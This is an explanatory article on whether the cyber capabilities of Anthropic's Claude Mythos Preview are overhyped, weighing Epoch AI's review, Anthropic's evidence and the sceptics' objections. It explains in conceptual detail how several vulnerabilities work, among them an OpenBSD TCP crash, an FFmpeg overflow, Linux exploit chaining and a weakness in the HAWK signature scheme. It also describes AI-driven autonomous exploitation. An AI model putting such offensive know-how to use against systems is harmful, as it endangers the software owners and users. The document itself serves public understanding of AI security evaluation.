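# Are Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities overhyped? Epoch AI's assessment and the evidence

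## Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and the question Epoch asked

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from general release. Anthropic said it did this because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which it described as a leap beyond earlier models. Some security experts thought the alarm was overdone. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress, weighed the public evidence in a newsletter article, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on 11 June 2026.

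Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not design specifically for hacking. The company's technical post of the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), attributed the model's security skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Holding back such a model is unusual. The nearest precedent in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* was GPT-2, which OpenAI temporarily withheld in 2019.

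Instead of launching Mythos Preview publicly, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software so that they could look for flaws and fix them, a programme it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven participants besides Anthropic: the technology companies Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, for use on their own code and on open-source projects.

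Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens if nothing is spent on input. The credits matter for the argument over the model's abilities because Glasswing gave its members a new model and a much larger budget at the same time, and spending more on a search for bugs tends to turn up more of them.

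Anthropic restricted the release so that defenders could start securing the most important systems before similar models became common. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier security tools had done, but thought attackers might benefit more at first if AI companies released them carelessly. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. It said it wanted ordinary users to have models of this class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

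On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 that had started in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for different levels of access to its models.

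### Two claims in one sentence

The disputed words come from the April announcement, in which Anthropic wrote that AI models had become strikingly able to "spot vulnerabilities and work out ways to exploit them", and that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". Epoch AI began its review by separating the two skills. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software that somebody could misuse. Exploit development means building something that uses a known weakness to make the software do what an attacker wants.

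A buffer overflow shows the difference. A buffer is memory that a program sets aside to hold data. Suppose a program reserves room for a name of 64 characters, then copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A longer name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Anyone who reads the code and notices the missing check has discovered a vulnerability, but they may know only that a very long name makes the program crash.

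To develop an exploit from there, the attacker has to work out what sits beside the buffer and which input would change it so that the program keeps running but does something its makers never intended. The attacker's goal is often arbitrary code execution (ACE), the ability to run any code they choose on the target. Operating systems and browsers have protections designed to prevent this, so many overflows never get beyond a crash.

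A model could be excellent at finding flaws and still leave an attacker with little to use, because some flaws are hard to exploit. For example, Anthropic publicised a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. The bug lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the proper area of memory, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

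Someone attacking through an unknown flaw must be able to both find it and exploit it. A defender can often repair a flaw without ever exploiting it, though a working exploit is good proof that the flaw is real. The practical consequences of a leap therefore depend on which ability improved. Better discovery helps both attackers and defenders find more unknown flaws. Better exploit development makes known flaws more dangerous and leaves software owners less time to patch them.

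### Terms used in the evidence

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about. The US standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *zero day attack*, defines the attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. An N-day is public and has a patch, but some machines still run the old version. Because the vulnerability has already been found, an attacker needs only the exploit. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that zero-days are useful for testing AI because nobody had written about them before the model found them. When a model finds an old, documented bug, it may be reproducing it from its training data.

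Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, partner organisations around the world assign and publish one record for each vulnerability. Researchers can count these records to see how many flaws become public each month, but the count lags behind discovery because finders normally keep a flaw private while the maintainers work on a fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the company had found with it, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of the rest.

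Many vulnerabilities also carry a severity rating, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's scale of 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score from 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warns that the score "is not a measure of risk". The database rates a flaw's built-in characteristics, leaving out how a particular organisation uses the software and whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. If a vendor discloses a flaw but gives no details, the database's staff assume the worst and score it 10. A jump in high and critical CVEs therefore means that more flaws were rated serious, but the danger to any one organisation may have risen by much more or much less.

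Some vulnerability reports are false positives, meaning they describe something that isn't a vulnerability. A maintainer may need hours to establish that, so a tool that produces many false positives can take up more of a project's time than it saves, even if some of its reports are good.

Nearly all the evidence about Mythos Preview concerns the model working with a scaffold, or harness, meaning the tools, prompts and filters that people put around a model so it can do a task. Anthropic's own scaffold for finding bugs was fairly simple. Carlini and colleagues put the software and its source code in a container with no internet connection, started Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might be weak, and ran the program to test its guesses. To avoid collecting the same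 bug hundreds of times, the researchers pointed each copy of the model at a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

How much credit such arrangements deserve is disputed. The security-training organisation SANS considers Mythos "less impressive than the workflow built around it", and notes that most security experiments with the model have used some kind of harness. A fair comparison between two models has to give them similar tools and a similar number of attempts, which published comparisons do not always do.

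The evidence repeatedly draws on two kinds of test, capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and cyber ranges. In a CTF challenge, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", to prove that the attack worked. These challenges mostly test single skills. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must complete a whole chain of attack steps. The British government's AI Security Institute built one called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to control of a corporate network, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that its ranges are easier than many real networks, because nobody is defending them and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. Success on a range is therefore good evidence of what a model can do against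 small, poorly defended systems, but little evidence of what it can do against well-guarded ones.

Test results also depend on which version of Mythos Preview the testers had. Some used an early internal checkpoint, a state of the model saved before it was finished, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version on 7 April. Epoch AI calls these the early version and the April version, and uses "Mythos Preview" alone to mean the April version.

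### Epoch AI and its review

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models. It now keeps databases on chips, data centres and AI models, and runs its own tests of new systems. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes the institute's aim as a neutral account of the field. Most of its money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million in donations from it since 2022. The institute has also done contract work for AI developers, with more business from Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, than from Anthropic, whose only listed project with Epoch is a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Epoch says that when choosing partners it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence.

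Timothée Chauvin, Alexander Barry, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho wrote the review. Epoch's staff pages list Barry as head of its Capabilities Tracking team and a former statistician, Denain as leader of its Insights team, and Ho as a senior researcher. Chauvin, who published a vulnerability detection benchmark in 2024, appears to have been a guest contributor, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the article by saying that he "joins Epoch researchers". The article ran in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter for shorter and more opinionated pieces. The institute as a whole does not necessarily endorse the views in these pieces, so "Epoch's verdict" is shorthand for the judgement of these four people.

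The authors worked from public evidence: benchmark scores, CVE counts, and accounts from organisations that had used the model. Some of these accounts came from Glasswing partners, and the authors warned against treating them as fully neutral because Anthropic had given the partners free credits. Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, two days before the article appeared. Most of the evidence concerned Mythos Preview, but the authors expected their conclusions to hold for both models.

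Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unsure how large the practical advance was in vulnerability discovery, where earlier models were already very good.

Anthropic holds that the model was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, serious enough to justify keeping it from the public. Sceptics say the company oversold the danger, though they disagree about how much of an advance the model was. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that a large fraction of professors in his field saw it as "pretty much more of the same", though he himself urged defenders to take it seriously. Epoch accepts Anthropic's claim about exploits and rejects the charge that the model's abilities are only hype, but could not establish from the public record how many more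 flaws Mythos Preview would find than an older model given the same budget.

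## Anthropic's case that the model is a leap

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the model, called Mythos Preview "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Anthropic bases most of its argument on real bugs rather than test scores. It ran the model on software that experts had examined for decades, and the model found flaws that nobody had reported.

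### Why Anthropic turned to unknown bugs

Anthropic's usual hacking tests had become too easy. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. Researchers call such a test saturated because the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

Models still had room to improve on CyberGym, another public benchmark, which asks them to reproduce a known weakness in an open-source program from a general description. With one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore failed about half as often as Opus 4.6, which is a clear gain but would hardly explain why a company kept a model from the public.

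Tests built on known bugs also let a model rely on memory. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. Testing on zero-days rules this out, although a model may still draw on what it has read about similar bugs, as human researchers do.

The team concentrated on memory-safety bugs, such as buffer overflows, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Operating systems and browsers are largely written in C and C++, which don't prevent these errors. Experts have audited the most important programs so often that the easy bugs are mostly gone, so finding any that remain is a hard test. The researchers also knew this type of bug well and could check their results with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors.

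That last advantage makes the memory bugs unusually solid evidence, but it doesn't extend to logic bugs. A logic bug is a gap between what code does and what its makers intended, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password. The program does nothing that an automatic tool would flag as forbidden. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found many logic bugs, including ways to become an administrator without logging in, but acknowledged that they couldn't confirm these as reliably.

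### How the search worked

Anthropic used its simple scaffold to find all the open-source bugs it described. To decide where to start, the model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that processes data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. Isolated copies of the model, given a one-paragraph prompt, then searched one file each. Each copy reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it. A final copy checked these reports and filtered out real but trivial bugs, such as those that would affect one user in a million.

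Human experts then checked the most severe findings before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers. For programs whose source code is secret, the model first reconstructed plausible source code from the finished program, then searched that reconstruction while checking its ideas against the original program.

Anthropic's argument relies partly on the simplicity of its procedure. The prompt gave no information about what the bug was or where to find it. The company had also used the same scaffold in its earlier bug hunts, so a better scaffold can't explain why Mythos Preview outperformed its predecessors. The number of runs might explain part of the improvement, since a thousand attempts will find more bugs than ten attempts.

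Using the procedure also takes little expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on a remote machine, and had a working exploit by morning. They don't say how often such requests failed, so this is evidence that the model can succeed but not that it usually does.

### The bugs Anthropic chose to show

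The oldest bug was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used on firewalls and routers. It had been there for 27 years, in the code for TCP, the protocol that computers use to send each other data in numbered pieces. The receiving computer tells the sender what has arrived. If it has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, it can report both ranges, and the sender then needs to resend only 11 to 14. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. When a report arrives, the code deletes any gap that the report covers and adds any new gap to the end of the list.

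OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. This was harmless unless a single report both deleted the last remaining gap and added a new one. The code would then try to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine would crash. The crash looked impossible because the two steps required contradictory starting points. To delete the gap, the range had to start at or before the beginning of the gap, and to add a new one, it had to start after everything the receiver had already reported.

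This is possible because TCP numbers its data up to about four billion and then starts again from zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative, which works as long as they are close together. Suppose that on a clock face the gap begins at 12 and the highest point reported so far is 2. Seven o'clock is five hours behind 12 by the shorter route and five hours ahead of 2, so it counts as both before the gap and after everything reported. OpenBSD never checked the start of the range, so an attacker could set it to such a number and crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP.

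The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A fairer figure is the total for all thousand runs, which was under $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. The OpenBSD bug, the most serious finding, lets an attacker knock a machine offline, perhaps repeatedly, but not take control of it. It is good evidence that the model can find subtle flaws, but provides little evidence about its skill at building exploits.

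The same is true of the 16-year-old bug in the video library FFmpeg. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and reserves one number to mean "no slice here". If a frame has an extremely large number of slices, FFmpeg eventually gives that number to a real slice, then treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. The original mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that automated testing tools had run the line of code five million times without catching the problem. The company also admitted that the bug was not of critical severity and would be hard to exploit. The search that found it took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several other flaws in FFmpeg.

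In Anthropic's third example, Mythos Preview exploited several vulnerabilities together in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user account complete control of the machine. A single flaw is often not enough because Linux loads its kernel at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. A second flaw that lets them read memory can reveal the kernel's location. Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen examples in which the model linked two, three or four flaws in this way.

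They also reported failures. Many of the Linux flaws the model found could be triggered remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of these, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it had found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart. It did succeed against FreeBSD, another operating system, where it found a flaw and used it to take control of a machine over the network, all without human help.

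### The crash ladder

Anthropic picked the individual bugs it presents as examples, and they don't show what an older model would have done with the same targets. The company's comparison on OSS-Fuzz, a project that runs automated tests on important open-source software, is more useful for that. Anthropic took about a thousand of the project's programs and ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where testing of a program can begin. It graded the worst crash the model produced on a five-tier scale, where tier 1 is a basic crash and tier 5 lets an attacker decide which instructions the program carries out next.

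| Worst crash produced | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 (at tier 3) | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes at the two lowest tiers as either older model. At the highest tier, it took full control of ten separate, fully patched programs, while neither older model got beyond a single crash at tier 3. Still, those ten successes came from about 7,000 runs, a rate of only one in 700. The models had the same number of attempts, but not necessarily the same budgets. The test is internal to Anthropic, so outsiders can't rerun it.

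The tier 5 results support Anthropic's claim of a leap better than the crash counts do. Mythos Preview doubled the number of crashes, which is a solid improvement, but the older models were already producing hundreds of them. It also reached tier 5, which the older models had not done at all. A separate test on known Firefox bugs also supports the claim, since Mythos Preview often built a working exploit and Opus 4.6 almost never did.

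### Evidence under seal

More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched at launch, so outsiders had to take most of Anthropic's claims on trust, including the claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and mostly agreed with its severity ratings, and Anthropic extrapolated from that sample to the rest.

Some support came from outside testers, who tried an early version of the model on private cyber ranges. It was the first model to complete one of these ranges, a simulated attack on a corporate network that the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. The result is not evidence about the thousands of unpublished bugs.

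For some of those bugs, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters, always the same string for the same document. In practice, nobody can recover the document from the string or find a different document that produces it. Anthropic could therefore publish the hash of a bug report in April and the report itself after a fix, and anyone could check that the company had not written or altered the report in the meantime.

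The April post contains 15 of these hashes. They cover browser exploits, flaws in cryptography libraries, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and several ways to take over Linux or FreeBSD machines. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. They also pointed out that a hash does not prove what a file contains, and that the file could be empty. Until Anthropic publishes the documents, the hashes show only that it had 15 files. Even then, the documents will cover only about a dozen of the thousands of findings.

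On 17 July the post still showed all 15 hashes and had not replaced any with links. The 135 days had run out by 20 August for any flaw that Anthropic had reported by launch day. It is not known how many of the 15 the company has opened since, because its disclosure dashboard, updated on 2 November, gives no figure. Three now-public bugs resemble ones from the April list: a certificate-checking flaw in the cryptography library Botan, a memory flaw in the virtual machine monitor Firecracker, and a FreeBSD flaw that gives a local user full control. The match is based only on their short descriptions.

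In May Anthropic started a separate and much larger ledger of hashes. Each hash covers a file that names the affected project, describes the bug and explains how to reproduce it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company publishes the file when the disclosure period ends, and readers can then check it against the hash. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them, and the dashboard listed 95 public CVE records. Outsiders can check far more than they could in April, although the details of most of the bugs are still unpublished. The totals also include bugs that other Claude models found, so they don't show how many Mythos Preview found.

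The date beside each hash in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash was published. A hash can prove only that the company had the file by the day the hash was published.

Patrick Garrity, who follows these disclosures for the security company VulnCheck, found the early record patchy. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted 27 fixed bugs in the ledger and ten others that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed. After an update in late August, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed bugs and 245 withdrawn entries, while the dashboard showed 421 patched bugs. An entry can be withdrawn for harmless reasons, such as an edit that changes its hash. But Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November after discovering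 that many of its reported bugs were duplicates of its other findings.

Future reports should become public sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity bugs, and to 45 for the rest, if the company reports them on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic can still make exceptions.

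### The attack on HAWK

In July Anthropic published a result that outsiders could check immediately. Mythos Preview had found a better way to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method for proving that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The weakness was in HAWK's mathematics, whereas the earlier bugs in cryptography libraries were programming errors.

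HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack easier if the attacker could find it efficiently. They did not know whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that an attacker could use, and Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK, which appealed partly because its keys were short, would need keys twice as long to regain its original level of security.

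The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable, but another pursued it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that it worked. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the project. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and released demonstration code with the announcement in July.

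The model also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form scrambles data in 7 rounds instead of 10, and the attack would need too much data for anyone to carry out. Mythos Preview found the improvement in about a week, after initially responding that the problem was too hard, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) noted on 28 July that neither result put any system in use at risk.

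The attack on HAWK is strong evidence that Mythos Preview can discover things experts have missed, and the finding doesn't depend on sealed files. It is weaker evidence of a leap over other models, because Anthropic compared the attack with earlier human work and not with what Opus 4.6 could have done with the same $100,000.

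## The sceptics' case that the danger was oversold

The best-known critics of the Mythos announcement mostly accepted that the bugs were real and that the model was capable. They objected that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims, that the launch was excellent publicity, that similar models were already on sale, that the software around a model mattered more than the model, and that most break-ins don't need a new flaw. Commentators often summarise these complaints as "Mythos is hype", but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

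Some critics were responding to Anthropic's admirers rather than to Anthropic itself. A few days after the launch, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, published an explainer titled *How scary is Claude Mythos?* The nonprofit said that the model "saturates" every existing test of offensive hacking and called it "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". Anthropic's own report was more modest and included the model's failures against Linux.

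The host, Rob Wiblin, later took that line back in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answering his own question with "I'm 50/50 on that". He had originally reasoned that the model seemed able to find serious zero-days in every major browser and operating system it tried, that top state hacking groups have similar abilities, and that those groups can get into any ordinary device with enough effort. On reflection, he noted that only the best state attackers have ever broken into iPhones remotely, and that Anthropic hadn't published enough to show that the model could defeat fully patched Windows, Mac and Linux machines. The model might find major flaws in all of these systems but be unable to combine enough flaws to get in. Wiblin still believed that AI had become a huge problem for computer security.

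### Claims that outsiders couldn't check

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, had not used Mythos Preview when he bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say". In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quoted a friend in cybersecurity who suspected the announcement was overhyped and summed it up as "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself". The friend believed some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Marcus praised Anthropic for holding the model back and concluded that governments should oversee such releases, since the public can't distinguish a real warning from an advertisement.

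Another post by Marcus, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, was harsher ("I feel that we were played"). One of its reasons was that in one test Anthropic had switched off sandboxing, which isolates risky code from the rest of a computer. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also complained that it was hard to tell how much better the model was while Anthropic kept it private. He wrote that its 16-point gain on CyberGym looked like solid incremental progress.

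*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the prominent security writer Bruce Schneier and the researcher David Lie, made the complaint more precise. It likened the announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported 89% agreement between its reviewers and the model on severity, but not how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. The model changes the field if it finds hundreds of real flaws with few mistakes, but if it also produces thousands of false positives, skilled people still have to sort through them.

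Schneier and Lie also noted that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux kernel. The model would probably do worse by itself on medical devices, industrial controllers or regional banking systems, but an attacker who knew one of those fields could compensate for its weaknesses. They wanted independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academics. They added that none of this was an indictment of Anthropic.

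Wiblin replied that the truth would come out either way, since Anthropic would lose credibility if it couldn't produce the bug reports behind its hashes. The AI Security Institute had also tested the model and called it "a step up" from earlier ones. These are fair answers to the charge that nobody could check anything, and the hundreds of patches since April have strengthened them. But the institute tested the model on CTF challenges and simulated networks, so its results are weak evidence of how well the model searches real source code. Neither the hashes nor the tests provide the false-positive rate that Schneier and Lie asked for.

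### The launch as publicity

In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and said it had worked, because reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. In an interview he posted as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, he said the evidence so far suggested the model might not be a step change.

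Schneier still took the danger seriously. In the same April post, he wrote that the new models produce effective exploits without human help, and that everyone panicking about the consequences "is correct about the problem", even if the timing was uncertain. He expected zero-day exploits to become cheap and plentiful. He objected to treating this as a story about one company's product because he thought other models were close behind or already as good.

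*FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), by Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, examined the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic said its model had found and exploited without human help. The flaw was a textbook buffer overflow, and FreeBSD lacked two protections that a modern Linux kernel would have had. FreeBSD's maintainers had released a patch on 26 March, twelve days before the launch. Three days after the patch, a group called Calif.io used the older Opus 4.6 to produce two working exploits in about four hours. Ottenheimer argued that if an older model on general sale could do this, the exploit was no reason to call Mythos Preview too dangerous to release.

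Ottenheimer had also suspected that an older Claude model found the bug. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wrote to tell him that Mythos Preview had found it. Carlini had built one scaffold for finding bugs and another for exploiting them, adapted both from Linux to FreeBSD, and started the runs. The model then found the flaw and wrote the exploit by itself. Carlini added that Anthropic had presented the case as an example of exploit development, so showing that cheap models could spot the flaw missed the point. Ottenheimer corrected his post but kept his conclusion, and complained that most readers would take "fully autonomously" to mean that nobody had set anything up.

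The Calif.io result is the best part of his argument because it concerns the skill Anthropic was advertising. But it covers only one easy target, and Opus 4.6 was working from a public advisory that identified the flaw, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the flaw first.

Others doubted that a company would hold back a product just for attention. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, argued that a developer that spends more than $1 billion training a model and doesn't release it can't recover the money, and that Anthropic's competitors would punish such a stunt. This is reasonable, but Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members once their credits ran out, which weakens the argument. Fox also noted that the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, who had no model to sell, had voiced concern. An announcement can be both good advertising and true, so Anthropic's motives are a reason to check its claims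 but don't show which ones are wrong.

### Similar models and the missing catastrophe

Sceptics argue that if Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, releasing an equally good model should have done visible harm. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available within weeks, and no disaster followed. The comparison between the two models comes from *How good is Mythos?*, published in early May by the newsletter Point Estimate. Using only public test scores, it estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability and roughly tied with GPT-5.5. It noted that this was hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' description of the model.

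David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that Mythos "is not magic" and "not a doomsday device" when he reposted the AI Security Institute's results for GPT-5.5, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI not a 'doomsday device' in cybersecurity, says David Sacks*. He considered Mythos the first of many models that would automate hacking tasks, and expected them to help harden systems by finding and patching bugs.

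Wiblin replied that the benchmarks in the comparison didn't test the ability that had alarmed people most, finding serious new flaws in important software. He also argued that progress along a straight line on a graph can still cross a threshold that matters in practice. And if GPT-5.5 really was as good, he thought people should worry more, because these abilities were spreading faster.

He also didn't think the lack of visible disasters proved much. Safeguards might be working, breaches might still be secret, criminals might be slow to adopt new tools, or Mythos Preview might be well ahead of the models they could get. The public could use GPT-5.5 only with its safeguards in place, so a quiet few weeks after its release are weak evidence of what an unrestricted model would do. OpenAI offered a more permissive version only to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos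 rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

Those weeks were also not entirely quiet. On 11 May Google announced that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral described this as the first known case of its kind. By late June Tom Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely downloadable models had caught up with Mythos Preview anyway. If he was right, withholding it had given defenders a few extra months at most.

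### The system around the model

Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argued that the advantage in this field "is the system, not the model". He divided the work into scanning a large codebase for suspicious places, recognising the flaw once the right code is in view, separating real flaws from false alarms, writing the patch and, sometimes, building an exploit. Anthropic's announcement presented these steps as one ability, which could suggest that they all need the most advanced model. In Fort's experience, the best model differed from step to step, and a cheap one was often good enough.

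Someone with a cheap model can search everywhere and rely on the surrounding system to discard the mistakes, rather than having to choose where to point it, as they would with an expensive model. Fort worried that organisations would think only a restricted model could do the job and so put off adopting tools that already worked. To support this case, AISLE showed small open models the code containing some of Anthropic's showcase bugs, and several recognised the problem.

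Fort acknowledged the experiment's limits. His models received the relevant function, often with a hint, and had no tools for running code. He wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree", and that building exploits might still require a model of its class. Many people who cited the experiment left these limits out. A large part of vulnerability discovery is finding the faulty function among millions of lines of code, and recognising the flaw in a function already selected is only part of the task. AISLE has since tried to answer this objection in *System Over Model*, which reports scans of whole codebases without hand-picked code.

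One researcher with early access to Mythos Preview partly supported Fort, telling Reuters that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with for months if not years" and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. But the researcher also said that Mythos Preview, given a weaker prompt, found more than earlier models. A better model can therefore replace some of the expertise that Fort thinks belongs in the system, which would benefit unskilled attackers most.

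Wiblin tried to separate the harness's effect from the model's using Mozilla's security fixes to its Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed about 25 flaws a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March 2026 with Opus 4.6 and a new harness, and 423 in April, when it used Mythos Preview. He judged by eye that the harness and the model had each made a large difference. His figures don't account for any extra time and computing Mozilla may have used in April. Wiblin also thought that Fort's argument, if correct, was not reassuring, because attackers can build good systems around cheap models too.

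### How most break-ins happen

Justin Elze of the security company TrustedSec thought the debate was distracting people from ordinary crime. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026) pointed out that ransomware gangs seldom need a new exploit. They buy stolen passwords, trick employees with fake emails, or use a known but unpatched flaw, and then move freely through a network with weak internal barriers. Most software flaws never matter in practice because attackers can't reach them or have easier ways in. *Is Anthropic’s Mythos a security reckoning, a clever marketing ploy or a distraction?*, a blog post from the British professional body CIISec, likewise called getting the basics right the most effective defence.

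Elze compared Mythos Preview to earlier scares. In the exploit-kit era, criminals could cheaply rent ready-made tools for attacking browsers, and the industry eventually removed the plug-ins that made these attacks easy. Thieves used to steal card numbers from shop tills until chip cards and encryption made the stolen data less useful. In both cases better design did more than faster patching, and he expected the same with AI.

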